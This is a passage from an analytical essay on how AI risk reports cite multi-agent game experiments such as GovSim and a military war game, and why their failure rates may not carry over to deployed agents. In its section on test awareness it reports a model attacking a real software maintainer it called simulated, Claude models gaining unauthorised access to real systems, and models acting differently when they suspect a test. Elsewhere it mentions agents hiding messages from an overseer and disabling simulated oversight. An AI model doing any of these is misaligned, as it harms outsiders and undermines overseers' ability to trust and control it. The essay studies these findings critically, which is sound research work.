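The case study also describes a mechanism in which one agent takes too much, others "often respond by increasing their own extraction rates", and the competition speeds up the collapse. This description follows a reference to older research on social dilemmas and may be about that research, but most readers will take it as an account of GovSim. The mechanism does not fit most of GovSim's failures. Seven of the 16 models emptied the resource in the first month of every run, before any agent knew what the others had taken. In a run that Piatti and colleagues chart in detail, a greedy newcomer took a large share in its first month, and the four established agents responded by talking it into taking less. Escalating greed may have occurred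 in other runs, but none of the measures that Piatti and colleagues define, such as survival time and equality of income, would detect it.

Hammond and colleagues hedge their conclusion, writing that such systems "may" repeat the tragedy of the commons if nobody adds protections. But they don't mention that the universalization sentence was enough protection for GPT-4o in every run. That result would help readers decide how worried to be about shared resources.

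Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy also uses one experiment, GovSim, to illustrate both conflict and two risk factors. One of these factors is selection pressures, meaning that training or users' choices favour agents with bad habits. GovSim's researchers used existing models without training them or selecting among them, so their results are at best indirect evidence about selection.

### Cars that yield to opposite sides

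Hammond and colleagues ran their own experiments only where they had no historical or published example. For miscoordination, they built a driving test with two copies of GPT-3.5. They trained one copy on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples and people reviewed them. In each simulation, a vision model described a road scene to both copies, which then chose what to do.

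Two copies without the special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The gap is too large to be chance, but it could come from the clash of conventions, from damage the extra training did to the models, or both. Testing two copies trained on the same country's rules would separate these effects.

The 77.5% applies only to this pairing. The researchers chose two conventions that cannot both work on one road, then measured how often they clashed. On real roads, cars mostly follow local rules, so the rate at which cars from different makers would block an ambulance depends on how often somebody installs software for the wrong country, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment does support the claim that two agents can fail together even when each follows a sensible rule, and Hammond and colleagues present it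 that way, calling the result "an example". They also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They think conflict and collusion may get worse, because those problems come from the agents' goals.

This case study is the most careful of the three discussed here. It gives the model, the number of simulations and a comparison group in one paragraph.

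### A war game and its summary

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight language-model agents in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every agent wrote private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. It could take up to three actions and send any number of messages. Another model, GPT-3.5, summarised the consequences for all the agents to read the next day. The prompt told agents that their actions would have real-world consequences.

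All eight agents in a run used the same model. Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios. One opened with an invasion, one with a cyberattack, and the "neutral" one had no opening incident. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 runs in all.

To measure escalation, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored level x as 2^x − 4. A de-escalating action scores −2, an ordinary one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. The agents never saw these scores. The researchers added up the scores for each nation's actions each day, then averaged the totals across the eight nations. The results for the neutral scenario were as follows.

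| Model | Violent actions (non-nuclear) | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

The average score is a poor guide to the danger. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat without taking any violent action, while Llama-2-Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons. This is partly because the score is weighted so that it takes six de-escalating actions to cancel one non-violent escalation. The score also adds actions up instead of averaging them, so a model that takes many actions can outscore a violent one. Rivera and colleagues also tried two other scoring schemes.

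GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 that its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, launched most of the nuclear strikes. Rivera and colleagues report its results separately because it does not represent models that companies deploy. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear strikes in any scenario.

Scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model in every scenario, but most increases were not statistically significant. The largest was GPT-3.5's in the neutral scenario, from 10.15 to 26.02. The paper reports this as a 256% rise, but it is a 156% rise. Even the neutral scenario had some conflict built in, because the prompts described some nations as wanting to overturn the world order and others as wanting to keep it. Rivera and colleagues call their results an "illustrative proof-of-concept". They warn that the prompts probably affected the agents'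 behavior, and that the findings are not a strong indication of how such agents would act in general.

Hammond and colleagues write in the taxonomy's summary that neutral starting conditions did not prevent "the rapid emergence of arms race dynamics and aggressive strategies", and that all five models "showed forms of escalation". Both statements match the paper, but they leave out the proof-of-concept label, the weak statistics and the conflicting national goals. They count GPT-4-Base among the five without mentioning that it lacked safety training. They also omit that two of the models never used nuclear weapons, but they don't mention nuclear weapons at all, though their use was the paper's most quotable result.

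Hammond and colleagues present the war game as evidence of what happens when AI tools or agents "inform military decision-making", but the agents in the game acted alone, with no human to reject a bad idea. Rivera and colleagues, who ran the game, think such models are more likely to be used to advise human commanders, but they did not test this. Because the experiment included no commanders, it does not show whether they would filter out the worst suggestions or come to approve them without thinking. A screenshot of Palantir's military planning software appears beside Hammond and colleagues' summary of the game. The software demonstration ran on GPT-NeoX-20B, which was not one of the five models in the war game.

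These omissions are more likely due to lack of space than to ignorance of the source. Three of the war game's six authors also co-wrote the taxonomy, and two of them contributed to the section that contains the summary. The summary covers 150 runs in about 100 words, and anyone writing a box that short will cut the conditions before the finding.

### One row in the *International AI Safety Report*

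The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its section on reliability has a table of "documented reliability issues", which gives one example for multi-agent systems, a failure to manage shared resources "because of a conflict between individual incentives and collective welfare goals". The table cites the GovSim paper (reference 627) for this example.

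Other rows describe things that happened to real people. A chatbot invented a reduced fare for bereaved airline passengers, and models have supplied legal briefs with precedents that do not exist. Nothing in the GovSim row tells the reader that the shared resources were simulated. All these failures are "documented", but in one case the document is a record of an airline's dealings with its customers, and in another it is a paper about an imaginary lake. (Checking is harder than it should be. Five other reference numbers in the table lead to the wrong entries, so that the airline example points to a study of ChatGPT as a lawyer.)

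The row has two further problems. Its label is "miscoordination and conflict", terms from Hammond and colleagues, but under their definitions GovSim is an example only of conflict, so the table has no example of miscoordination. The row also attributes the failure to conflicting incentives, whereas Piatti and colleagues suggest that the models could not foresee the long-term effects of greed. The remedy depends on the cause, because bad incentives need quotas or penalties to correct them, while a better model or a clearer prompt may be enough to fix poor foresight. GovSim gives some support to both explanations, since the game does reward individual greed in the short run, but the row presents conflicting incentives as the settled cause.

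Two pages later, Bengio and colleagues add the missing caution, writing that evidence for multi-agent failures in deployed systems "remains limited". They repeat the point about collusion and correlated failures in a list of evidence gaps, and note that some problems show up only in real use. Anyone who reads the whole section will get a fair picture, but tables are the part of a long report that people copy into slides and briefings, and this one doesn't include the caveat.

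Elsewhere in the same report, the writers handle laboratory evidence better. The chapter on loss of control has the heading "Models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory settings", which includes both an alarming claim and the source of the evidence.

The report also draws on GovSim indirectly. Bengio and colleagues cite the taxonomy for the general statement that agents can miscoordinate, conflict or collude, and the taxonomy uses GovSim to illustrate conflict. The two sources for the claim that agents mismanage shared resources therefore rely on the same 240 runs. The taxonomy adds other examples of conflict, including the war game, but no new data on shared resources.

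The table below follows GovSim through the two reports.

| In the GovSim paper | Hammond and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The setting is a simulation | Clear from the case study | Clear only from the reference list |
| GPT-4o survived 53.3% of runs, and every other model fewer | 54%, for "the most advanced" models | No figure |
| GPT-4o scored 100%, 20% and 40% in the three scenarios | Missing | Missing |
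| One added sentence took GPT-4o to 100% in all three | Missing, apart from a general mention of protections | Missing |
| Agents may fail to foresee long-term effects | Missing; a cascade of greed instead | Missing; conflicting incentives instead |
| Real resources are more complicated | Missing from the case study, but a general call for checks against deployment | Missing from the table, but a caveat in the text |

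Leaving out the survival rate arguably improved the row in the international report. Without a percentage, the row states only that failures occurred, and nobody can mistake it for a forecast. But the omission also removed any indication of which agents failed, or where.

### From reports to guidance for developers

By mid-2026, advice on how to build and run agents covered the same failure modes. After a meeting in Singapore that May, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries set out priorities for AI safety research, with a companion document on managing AI agents. One of the companion document's ten principles is multi-agent stability. It says that a system of agents should withstand failures that come from their interaction, such as feedback loops and cascades, which can occur even when each agent works well alone and nobody has attacked the system.

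Most of the support for this principle comes from other frameworks. A Chinese standards report lists resource overload among the threats to multi-agent systems. The taxonomy from Hammond and colleagues covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but is cited this time without the case studies behind it. Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps* describes congestion that overwhelms shared resources. The discussion gives no failure rate for any of these and mentions neither GovSim nor any El Farol game. Microsoft's large-scale tests of interacting agents come closest to direct evidence, but they concern false information and attacks that spread through a network, not agents crowding a resource.

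*AI Agent Traps* is an awkward source for the stability principle. It catalogues ways to attack agents by manipulating their environment, including congestion, but the principle concerns failures that need no attacker. Evidence that an attacker can lure a thousand agents to one server is not evidence that a thousand agents will crowd it unprompted, even if both may cause the same outage. The Ezaki experiments would have been more relevant, since up to sixteen agents herded onto one server with no attacker present.

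At this stage a reader can no longer see that the evidence on shared resources came from models released by spring 2024, or that a sentence in the prompt could change the results. Hammond and colleagues' statement that most multi-agent risks "have not yet emerged" is also missing. The contributors do keep one important qualification, acknowledging that the evidence behind their ten principles varies in maturity and naming multi-agent systems as an area of continuing research.

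The advice in these documents needs little evidence to justify it. They recommend that developers work out how errors could spread between agents, and that those who deploy agents test them together as well as singly. Examples from industry include limits on how far one fault can spread and on how many agents run at once. Such precautions are worth taking if they impose little burden and the failures are possible at all. Justifying a more burdensome measure, such as a ban on agents in some sector, would require evidence of how often the failures happen, which none of these documents provides.

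### What a taxonomy can reasonably leave out

A defender of the taxonomy could fairly reply that most of the missing details don't matter for its purpose. Hammond and colleagues need only one sound case to list the exhaustion of a shared resource as a form of conflict, and GovSim provides more than 200. Whether the best survival rate was 53.3% or 54% doesn't affect whether the entry belongs. Waiting for field data would also defeat the purpose of the list.

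Field data was also scarce. Hammond and colleagues describe groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare in early 2025. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a December 2024 survey of 67 deployed agents, most of which specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. They also point out that governments risk either acting too early or waiting too long for proof.

Hammond and colleagues don't claim that their experiments settle the matter. In both the summary and the conclusion, they call for "studies of how well these tests and simulations match real-world deployments". They also want more realistic simulations of agent networks and admit that some of the dynamics they describe are hard to test even in toy settings.

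This defence justifies the entry on the list but not everything written beneath it. GovSim shows that language-model agents can exhaust a resource in a game. Applying that result to deployed agents also requires an argument that firms will give them similar incentives, with no enforced quota and nobody monitoring the resource. Hammond and colleagues begin such an argument with a small example of their own. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later and then cancel the rest. If many people had such assistants, restaurants would fill up with bookings that nobody meant to keep. The example isn't based on an experiment, but it explains why the agents would behave this way and what currently stops people from doing it, which is the effort of making all those calls. It also suggests that restaurants could address the problem by charging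 for cancellations. The example is at least as good a reason to expect trouble outside the laboratory as the 54% figure.

A taxonomy does not need percentages, and including one can do harm because readers will use it. They could take "nearly half of all cases" as the rate at which AI agents destroy what they share, and a hurried official could put it into an impact assessment. Authors who want to include numbers can give them separately for each model, as the taxonomy does elsewhere. In a case study on hidden messages, Hammond and colleagues report that GPT-4 got its messages past an overseer 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%. The reader can see that the rate depends on the model and that a new model will need a new test.

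The international report could do the same for GovSim by changing its table entry to "In a 2024 simulation, groups of GPT-4o agents exhausted a shared resource in 7 of 15 runs," which is only one word longer than the current entry.

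## Why a result may not carry over to deployed agents

Even a carefully worded citation doesn't show whether agents outside the game would fail in the same way. The result may not even show why they failed in the game, because an agent that has lost track of events can still return a legal move. If agents empty a lake, the survival rate is the same whether they overfished for their own gain or miscounted the fish.

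### Did the agents understand the game?

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested comprehension before they interpreted any behaviour. In their idealised race between two AI companies, each company chooses Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves it forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1.0 against a Safe rival and 2.0 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. When it ends, the company in front wins 100 points, or the two split them if they are level. But a company that finishes first or level may lose everything it has earned. The probability is the share of its rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for each race.

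Playing this game well requires keeping track of who is ahead and how much risk has built up. Suppose that a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Safe. A company that also chooses Safe every time earns 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A company that chooses Unsafe just once finishes in front with 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, so it earns about 99 points on average. An agent that cannot keep track will miss this opportunity, and its repeated Safe choices will look like caution.

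The researchers put 41 questions about the game to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, and collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

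This model would have passed a test that asked only about the rules, although it got nearly four in five updates wrong. Part of the weakness was arithmetic, since accuracy was 75.6% with a verified calculation in the prompt and 52.1% without one.

Pham and colleagues also changed how the game was presented without changing the game itself. In one test, agents got a card listing what each choice would bring in the current round. The share of Unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, while average payoffs hardly changed. With 30 races in each condition, the confidence intervals overlap, so the rise could be due to chance.

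In a second test, the researchers told the game through eight different stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six comparisons between a story and a plain version of the game showed a difference in behaviour when P stood for Safe, but none of them did when Q stood for Safe. The choice of letter would not affect a player who understood the game. But the model failed the comprehension test for this version, with only 12.5% of its state updates correct, and the researchers had not fully separated the effect of the letters from the effect of repeating the experiment. They therefore describe the result as sensitivity to the prompt and draw no conclusion about strategy.

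The size of the payoffs can also change how agents play. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game's logic unchanged, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that it altered how often agents cooperated. The study covered 12,000 pairs of players and five languages, and the size of the effect depended on the model and the language.

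A failure caused by poor comprehension can still do harm. If a firm deploys an agent that loses count, the shared resource still runs out. But the cause affects the likely remedy and how long the result will hold, because a later model may count better. Even Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in the Qwen model, although their main behavioural results come from seven other models, including Claude Opus 5 and several versions of Gemini. Nobody knows how those models would have scored on the 41 questions.

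### Does the game measure the trait in its name?

Pham and colleagues compared those seven models' play in the two-player race with published records of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, but the rival's previous move carried only 7% of the weight in a statistical model of its choices, compared with 48% in the one for people. The researchers also grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none.

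GPT-5 Nano looks like the most trustworthy model on these figures, but a much larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 standard games. GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative, cooperating 1.5% of the time in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time in those games, but chose Unsafe 73% of the time in the race.

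The two results are compatible because the games have different payoffs. In the race, an Unsafe choice endangers the player's own winnings, so a selfish agent that dislikes risk may choose Safe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish choice carries no such danger. A "Safe" rate can therefore come from concern for others, a missed opportunity or fear of loss, and the game does not justify treating it as a measure of a model's attitude to safety. Pham and colleagues also warn against this interpretation.

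The prompt can also outweigh any disposition the model has. When Pham and colleagues assigned each company's executive an appetite for risk, moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, risk preference measured before the race had almost no relation to how they played (r = −0.015).

When GovSim agents discuss the fishery, their messages can read as if each agent is tracking what the others want. *Mind or Message?* (2026) points out that a transcript alone cannot distinguish agents that track a partner's hidden aims from agents that only produce suitable sentences. Anyone can check from the fish stock whether the lake collapsed, so the distinction matters little for that claim. But it matters a great deal for a claim that negotiation prevented the collapse, because agents that do not track their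 partners may stop cooperating when the conversation takes a less familiar course.

### Textbook games

The Prisoner's Dilemma, El Farol and the tragedy of the commons appear in many textbooks, lecture notes and blog posts, and therefore in the text that language models train on. A model may recognise the game and repeat the standard answer. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that gave perfect answers for well-known games. They generated random games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and presented each as a bare table of numbers. The model had to propose how often each player should choose each option, and it succeeded if neither player could gain much by departing from its proposal.

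| Method | 2 options each | 3 options each | 5 options each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Choosing every option equally often | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Picking the option with the least bad worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |

The model did much worse than a one-sentence rule, even when scored on the best of its four attempts at each game. Showing it three solved examples cut its success on the smallest games from 34% to 10%. Further training on small games raised its success on the five-option games to 61%, so a model of this size can learn something closer to calculation.

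Some of the drop between familiar and unfamiliar games may reflect harder arithmetic. Textbook games tend to have simple solutions, such as choosing each option half the time, while a random payoff table may require more complicated fractions. The result also comes from one small model playing games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, which is not true of commons games.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that models reason, based on tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It gives three reasons: the models met situations that no earlier tournament could have contained, they played in distinct styles, and their written explanations adapted to their opponents. The first reason is the strongest. Distinct styles could come from different training, and Reid and colleagues caution that an agent's stated reasons may not match the process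 that produced its choice. A model could also combine memory and reasoning by starting from a remembered strategy and adjusting it during play.

Agents may behave differently in deployment because they no longer see the cues that let them recognize a well-known game. An agent requesting computing time sees queue lengths and error messages, not the Santa Fe bar of the El Farol problem. If recognizing the game made agents more restrained in the experiment, they may do worse in deployment, but if it led them to play a stock selfish strategy, they may do better. Researchers can easily test the effect of recognition by keeping the payoffs and changing the description, as Curvo and colleagues did when they turned GovSim's fishery into a game about household trash.

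### Agents that suspect a test

A prompt to choose side A or side B does not resemble a job, and a model may behave differently when nothing seems to be at stake. Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer uninvolved in the exercise, and described this person as simulated.

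Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with simulated tools, so that nobody was at risk. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. The more they added, the more likely the model was to answer, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not fall. An explicit instruction not to attack had a much stronger effect, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

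Game designers sometimes add a sentence to the prompt to raise the stakes. Rivera and colleagues, for example, told the agents in their war game that their actions would have real-world consequences. The replay gives reason to doubt that such a sentence has much effect. It also shows that asking an agent what it believes about its situation is a poor substitute for observing what it does. But the finding covers only one kind of task, and the gap between answers and actions varied in size across models.

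A model may behave worse than it would in deployment if it thinks it is in a simulation, or better if it recognises that its conduct is being tested. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the full attack 60% of the time, while Anthropic's later models did so 1% of the time or less. But the later models also considered far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests.

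Bad behaviour still matters even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is good advice for deciding whether a failure is possible, but the failure rate in a test is still not a forecast of the rate in deployment.

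Test awareness probably affects behavior more in some games than in others. A model can easily guess that an evaluator would prefer it not to launch a nuclear strike. It has no similar hint about whether to choose server A or server B in a congestion game, so if agents crowd onto one server, they are less likely to be doing it to please an evaluator, or to stop because they notice one.

### The transfer formula

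Even if the agents understand the game and treat it as real, the deployed population may work under other conditions. The law of total probability shows what a forecast would need:

P_deployed(failure) = Σ_z P_game(failure | z) × P_deployed(z)

Here z is a set of conditions, P_game(failure | z) is the failure rate when researchers play the game under those conditions, and P_deployed(z) is the share of deployed groups that work under them. The formula multiplies the two for each set of conditions and adds up the products.

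Take an invented example. A rate limiter is software that caps how many requests an agent can send in a given time. Suppose that groups of agents fail in 50% of runs without a limiter and in 5% with one, and that 90% of deployed groups have one. The expected failure rate in deployment is

0.50 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.095, or 9.5%.

A report that quoted the 50% would overstate the problem fivefold. To correct for this, Reid and colleagues' safety factor, which multiplies simulated failure rates, would have to be 0.19. A cautious analyst who chose a factor of two would double the overstatement.

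If the researchers had never tested the limiter, the groups without one would still contribute 5 percentage points to the total failure rate. The other 90% of groups could fail never, always or anywhere in between, so the total could lie anywhere from 5% to 95%. Running the original game another thousand times would make the 50% more precise but leave this range 90 points wide. A small experiment with a limiter would narrow it considerably.

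In the AI race experiment by Pham and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe about 33% of the time on average, but almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The average therefore depends on the mix of risk levels in the experiment. If nine in ten real races carried a low risk, the same agent would choose Unsafe about 90% of the time, even if it behaved the same way at each risk level.

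The formula assumes that agents fail as often in deployment as in the game when z is the same. This holds only if z includes everything that affects how often they fail. If operators install limiters mainly on their busiest systems, for instance, groups with limiters will face heavier traffic than those in the experiment, and the 5% figure will be too low. But even five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations, and for most of them nobody has measured either the failure rate or the share of deployed agents.

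### Conditions that the games leave out

**Mixed models.** Many experiments give every agent in a group the same model, and the results depend heavily on which model it is. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), where agents decide how many of 20 tokens to contribute, cooperation in same-model groups was 100% for Claude, 64% for DeepSeek, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. Averaging these rates would not predict how a mixed group behaves, because a single agent can change the outcome. In Curvo and colleagues' rerun of GovSim, one GPT-4o-mini agent was enough to ruin a fishery of GPT-4-turbo agents. The condition z therefore has to describe the whole group. With six models and five places, there are 252 possible groups, and only six of them contain a single model. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that models cooperated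 more with partners whose internal representations resembled their own. Same-model tests may therefore make cooperation look easier than it will be among agents from competing firms. In a congestion game, however, a mixed group might do better than a same-model group.

**Group size.** Most of these games have only a few players. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that strategies based on reputation or reciprocity are harder to apply in larger groups. A population of thousands may lose these supports for cooperation, but it may also be easier to manage statistically, because random differences between agents tend to cancel out.

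**Software limits.** The effect of some software limits can be calculated without an experiment. If the program in GovSim capped each of the five agents' catch at 10 tons a month, the lake could never collapse, whatever model the agents ran on. But the same cap would not protect the lake from six agents, who would empty it in the third month if each took 10 tons. Simplified software can also hide failures, so deployment could turn out worse than the game as well as better. Reid and colleagues point out that a short menu of actions doesn't show whether an agent can decide when to use its tools, and that tidy inputs hide any trouble it would have with the messy ones it will meet in deployment.

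**Human intervention.** Whether a supervisor helps depends on how fast the failure happens. Someone who checked GovSim's lake once a month would have several chances to stop a group that took one ton too many per agent, but none to stop a group that caught everything in the first harvest. A human who can only approve or reject an agent's plan may also miss a problem that someone watching the shared resource would see, because a plan can look reasonable on its own and still be one of a thousand identical plans. Reid and colleagues warn that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the full system, which can mask coordination problems until the extra supervision ends.

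An operator may replace an agent's model while keeping everything else the same, and this can change how often the agent cooperates. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Over four generations of Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would slightly less than double defection, from 49.7% to 93.7%, though the paper mistakenly warns of a 33-fold increase. The 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Size matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. None of these trends would have allowed anyone to predict the next model's rate, and the models in the study are no longer the newest.

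### Which criticisms of social simulation apply

Some of the harsh criticism of using language models to simulate people also applies to studies of AI agents, but the most common complaint does not. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that language models act like an "average persona" and lack the variety of a human population. Fewer than half of the 21 studies they reviewed had checked how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those that checked found less variety than among people. This is a serious flaw in a simulated electorate, but in a study of AI agents the sameness is a fact about the population being studied and may cause the crowding. The relevant comparison is with deployed agents, and an experiment that gives every agent the same prompt may have less variety than a market in which each firm writes its own.

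Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, propose minimum checks for exploratory simulations. The pattern should persist when researchers change the random seed, paraphrase the prompt or switch to another model, and the claim must be falsifiable. Most of these checks apply unchanged to AI agents, but a claim about GPT-4o alone doesn't need to be tested on another model such as Claude. That check is needed for claims about "AI agents" in general, which is how most risk reports cite these results.

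Taillandier and colleagues also warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous simulated environment makes agents seem credible even though nobody has validated their behaviour. Games between AI agents carry the opposite risk. They can seem realistic because the agents may be the same models that firms deploy, even though a few lines of arithmetic simulate the lake or power grid. Validating the environment means checking whether the game's incentives, delays and limits resemble real ones.

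The review concludes that current methods don't support precise numerical forecasts from unconstrained language models, partly because the results depend so much on the prompt. That conclusion is about forecasts of human societies, but results depend on the prompt at least as much when the simulated agents represent AI agents rather than people.

### The defence of simple games

A defender of these experiments can reply that a simple game is meant to isolate one mechanism, not to resemble the world, and that adding meters, managers and contracts would only make the mechanism harder to see. The economist Robert Sugden made a related defence of economic models in a 2000 essay on "credible worlds". He argued that a good model is an invented world that could be real, much as the events of a realistic novel could have happened. Readers who find the model credible may reason by analogy that what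 causes an outcome in it could cause a similar outcome in reality.

Wu and colleagues use Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a standard example, to argue that simulations should explain patterns instead of copying particular societies. Households in the model move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and even mild preferences of this kind can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The model shows that segregation does not require strong prejudice, but it does not describe an actual city or predict any city's rate of segregation.

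This defence fits language-model agents less well than Schelling's households, because nobody can follow step by step how a language model gets from a prompt to a choice. In Schelling's model, anyone can follow the rule from one move to the next and see why the neighbourhoods divide. With language models, researchers have to find the mechanism behind a game's outcome by changing one thing at a time, as Ezaki and colleagues did for herding. The cause of the failures in GovSim is less certain.

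Some games are also more plausible than others. Many firms already run agents on the same few models, so it is easy to imagine identical agents reacting to the same status report. A population whose tribes the programmer's code created, as in Johnson's experiment, is less plausible.

If a game isolates a credible mechanism, it can support claims that an effect is possible and claims about what causes it. For example, it can justify saying that agents with the same model and the same information can crowd one option while another goes unused, which gives engineers a reason to check for this in their own systems. It cannot support claims about how often this happens, because conditions that could plausibly occur are not necessarily common.

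Comparative claims fall in between. If one design fails less often than another under every condition found in deployment, the transfer formula implies that it will fail less often overall, whatever the share of each condition, because every term in its sum is smaller. If the better design changes from one condition to another, the overall comparison depends on those shares. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiments, for example, displaying request counts helped one model's groups during an outage and slowed another model's groups when there was none. An operator deciding whether to display such counts would have to test its own model under both conditions and check its logs to see how often its servers go down.

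## What games with human players predicted outside the laboratory

Economists have drawn conclusions from games with human players for much longer. By 1998 they were publishing more than 200 papers a year on laboratory experiments, and some have since gone to fishing ponds, forests and trade shows to see whether people act there as they did in the games. None of the language-model experiments described so far has a matching field study, so the human studies are a useful guide to how much of a game's result tends to hold outside it.

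### Levitt and List's objection

Most of the dispute concerns games about generosity and cooperation. In a dictator game, for example, one player receives $10 and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. Many players give something, and some economists took this as evidence that fairness matters in real markets. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World*, objected that people in a laboratory also respond to being watched by a researcher, to the game's wording and stakes, and to their own sense of what is right. They added that volunteers may differ from the people whose behaviour the researcher wants to predict.

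Levitt and List put this into a simple model of how much a person values an action a:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the value of the money the action brings, M is its moral cost or benefit, v is the stakes, n is the strength of the social norm against the action, and s is the degree of scrutiny. More scrutiny raises the moral cost of a selfish choice, so people should act less selfishly in a laboratory than in a market where nobody is watching. This prediction is more useful than a general discount on laboratory results, or than the safety factor that Reid and colleagues suggest for agent simulations, because it gives a reason to expect an error in one direction.

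Levitt and List's best evidence comes from dealers in sports cards. In a laboratory, the dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. At a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment, they gave better cards for higher offers only if the buyer could check the quality and might come back. In another study that Levitt and List cite, people who had never given to certain charities gave those charities 60% of the money they had in the laboratory.

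Levitt and List wanted economists to keep using laboratories. They wrote that "some number from a laboratory estimate is better than no number", provided a theory connects the estimate to the setting where someone wants to use it. They applied the same condition to field data, since the findings of a study of card dealers may not hold in other markets.

*Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (Kremer, 2024) discusses the best-known reply, by the Caltech economist Colin Camerer. Camerer distinguished two views of what an experiment is for. On the scientific view, it tests a general theory of how people respond to rules and incentives, and a laboratory is as good a place to do that as any market. On the policy view, it stands in for a particular setting, and any mismatch with that setting is a flaw. He also argued that experimenters can vary scrutiny, stakes and the choice of participants, and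 that laboratory and field results had mostly agreed where researchers closely matched the laboratory to the field.

A risk report that uses a game to warn about deployed agents takes the policy view, so the first of these arguments does not support that use. The claim about close matches is empirical, and Al-Ubaydli and List answered in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that nobody could draw strong conclusions about it without many more field experiments.

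### A fishery with real fish

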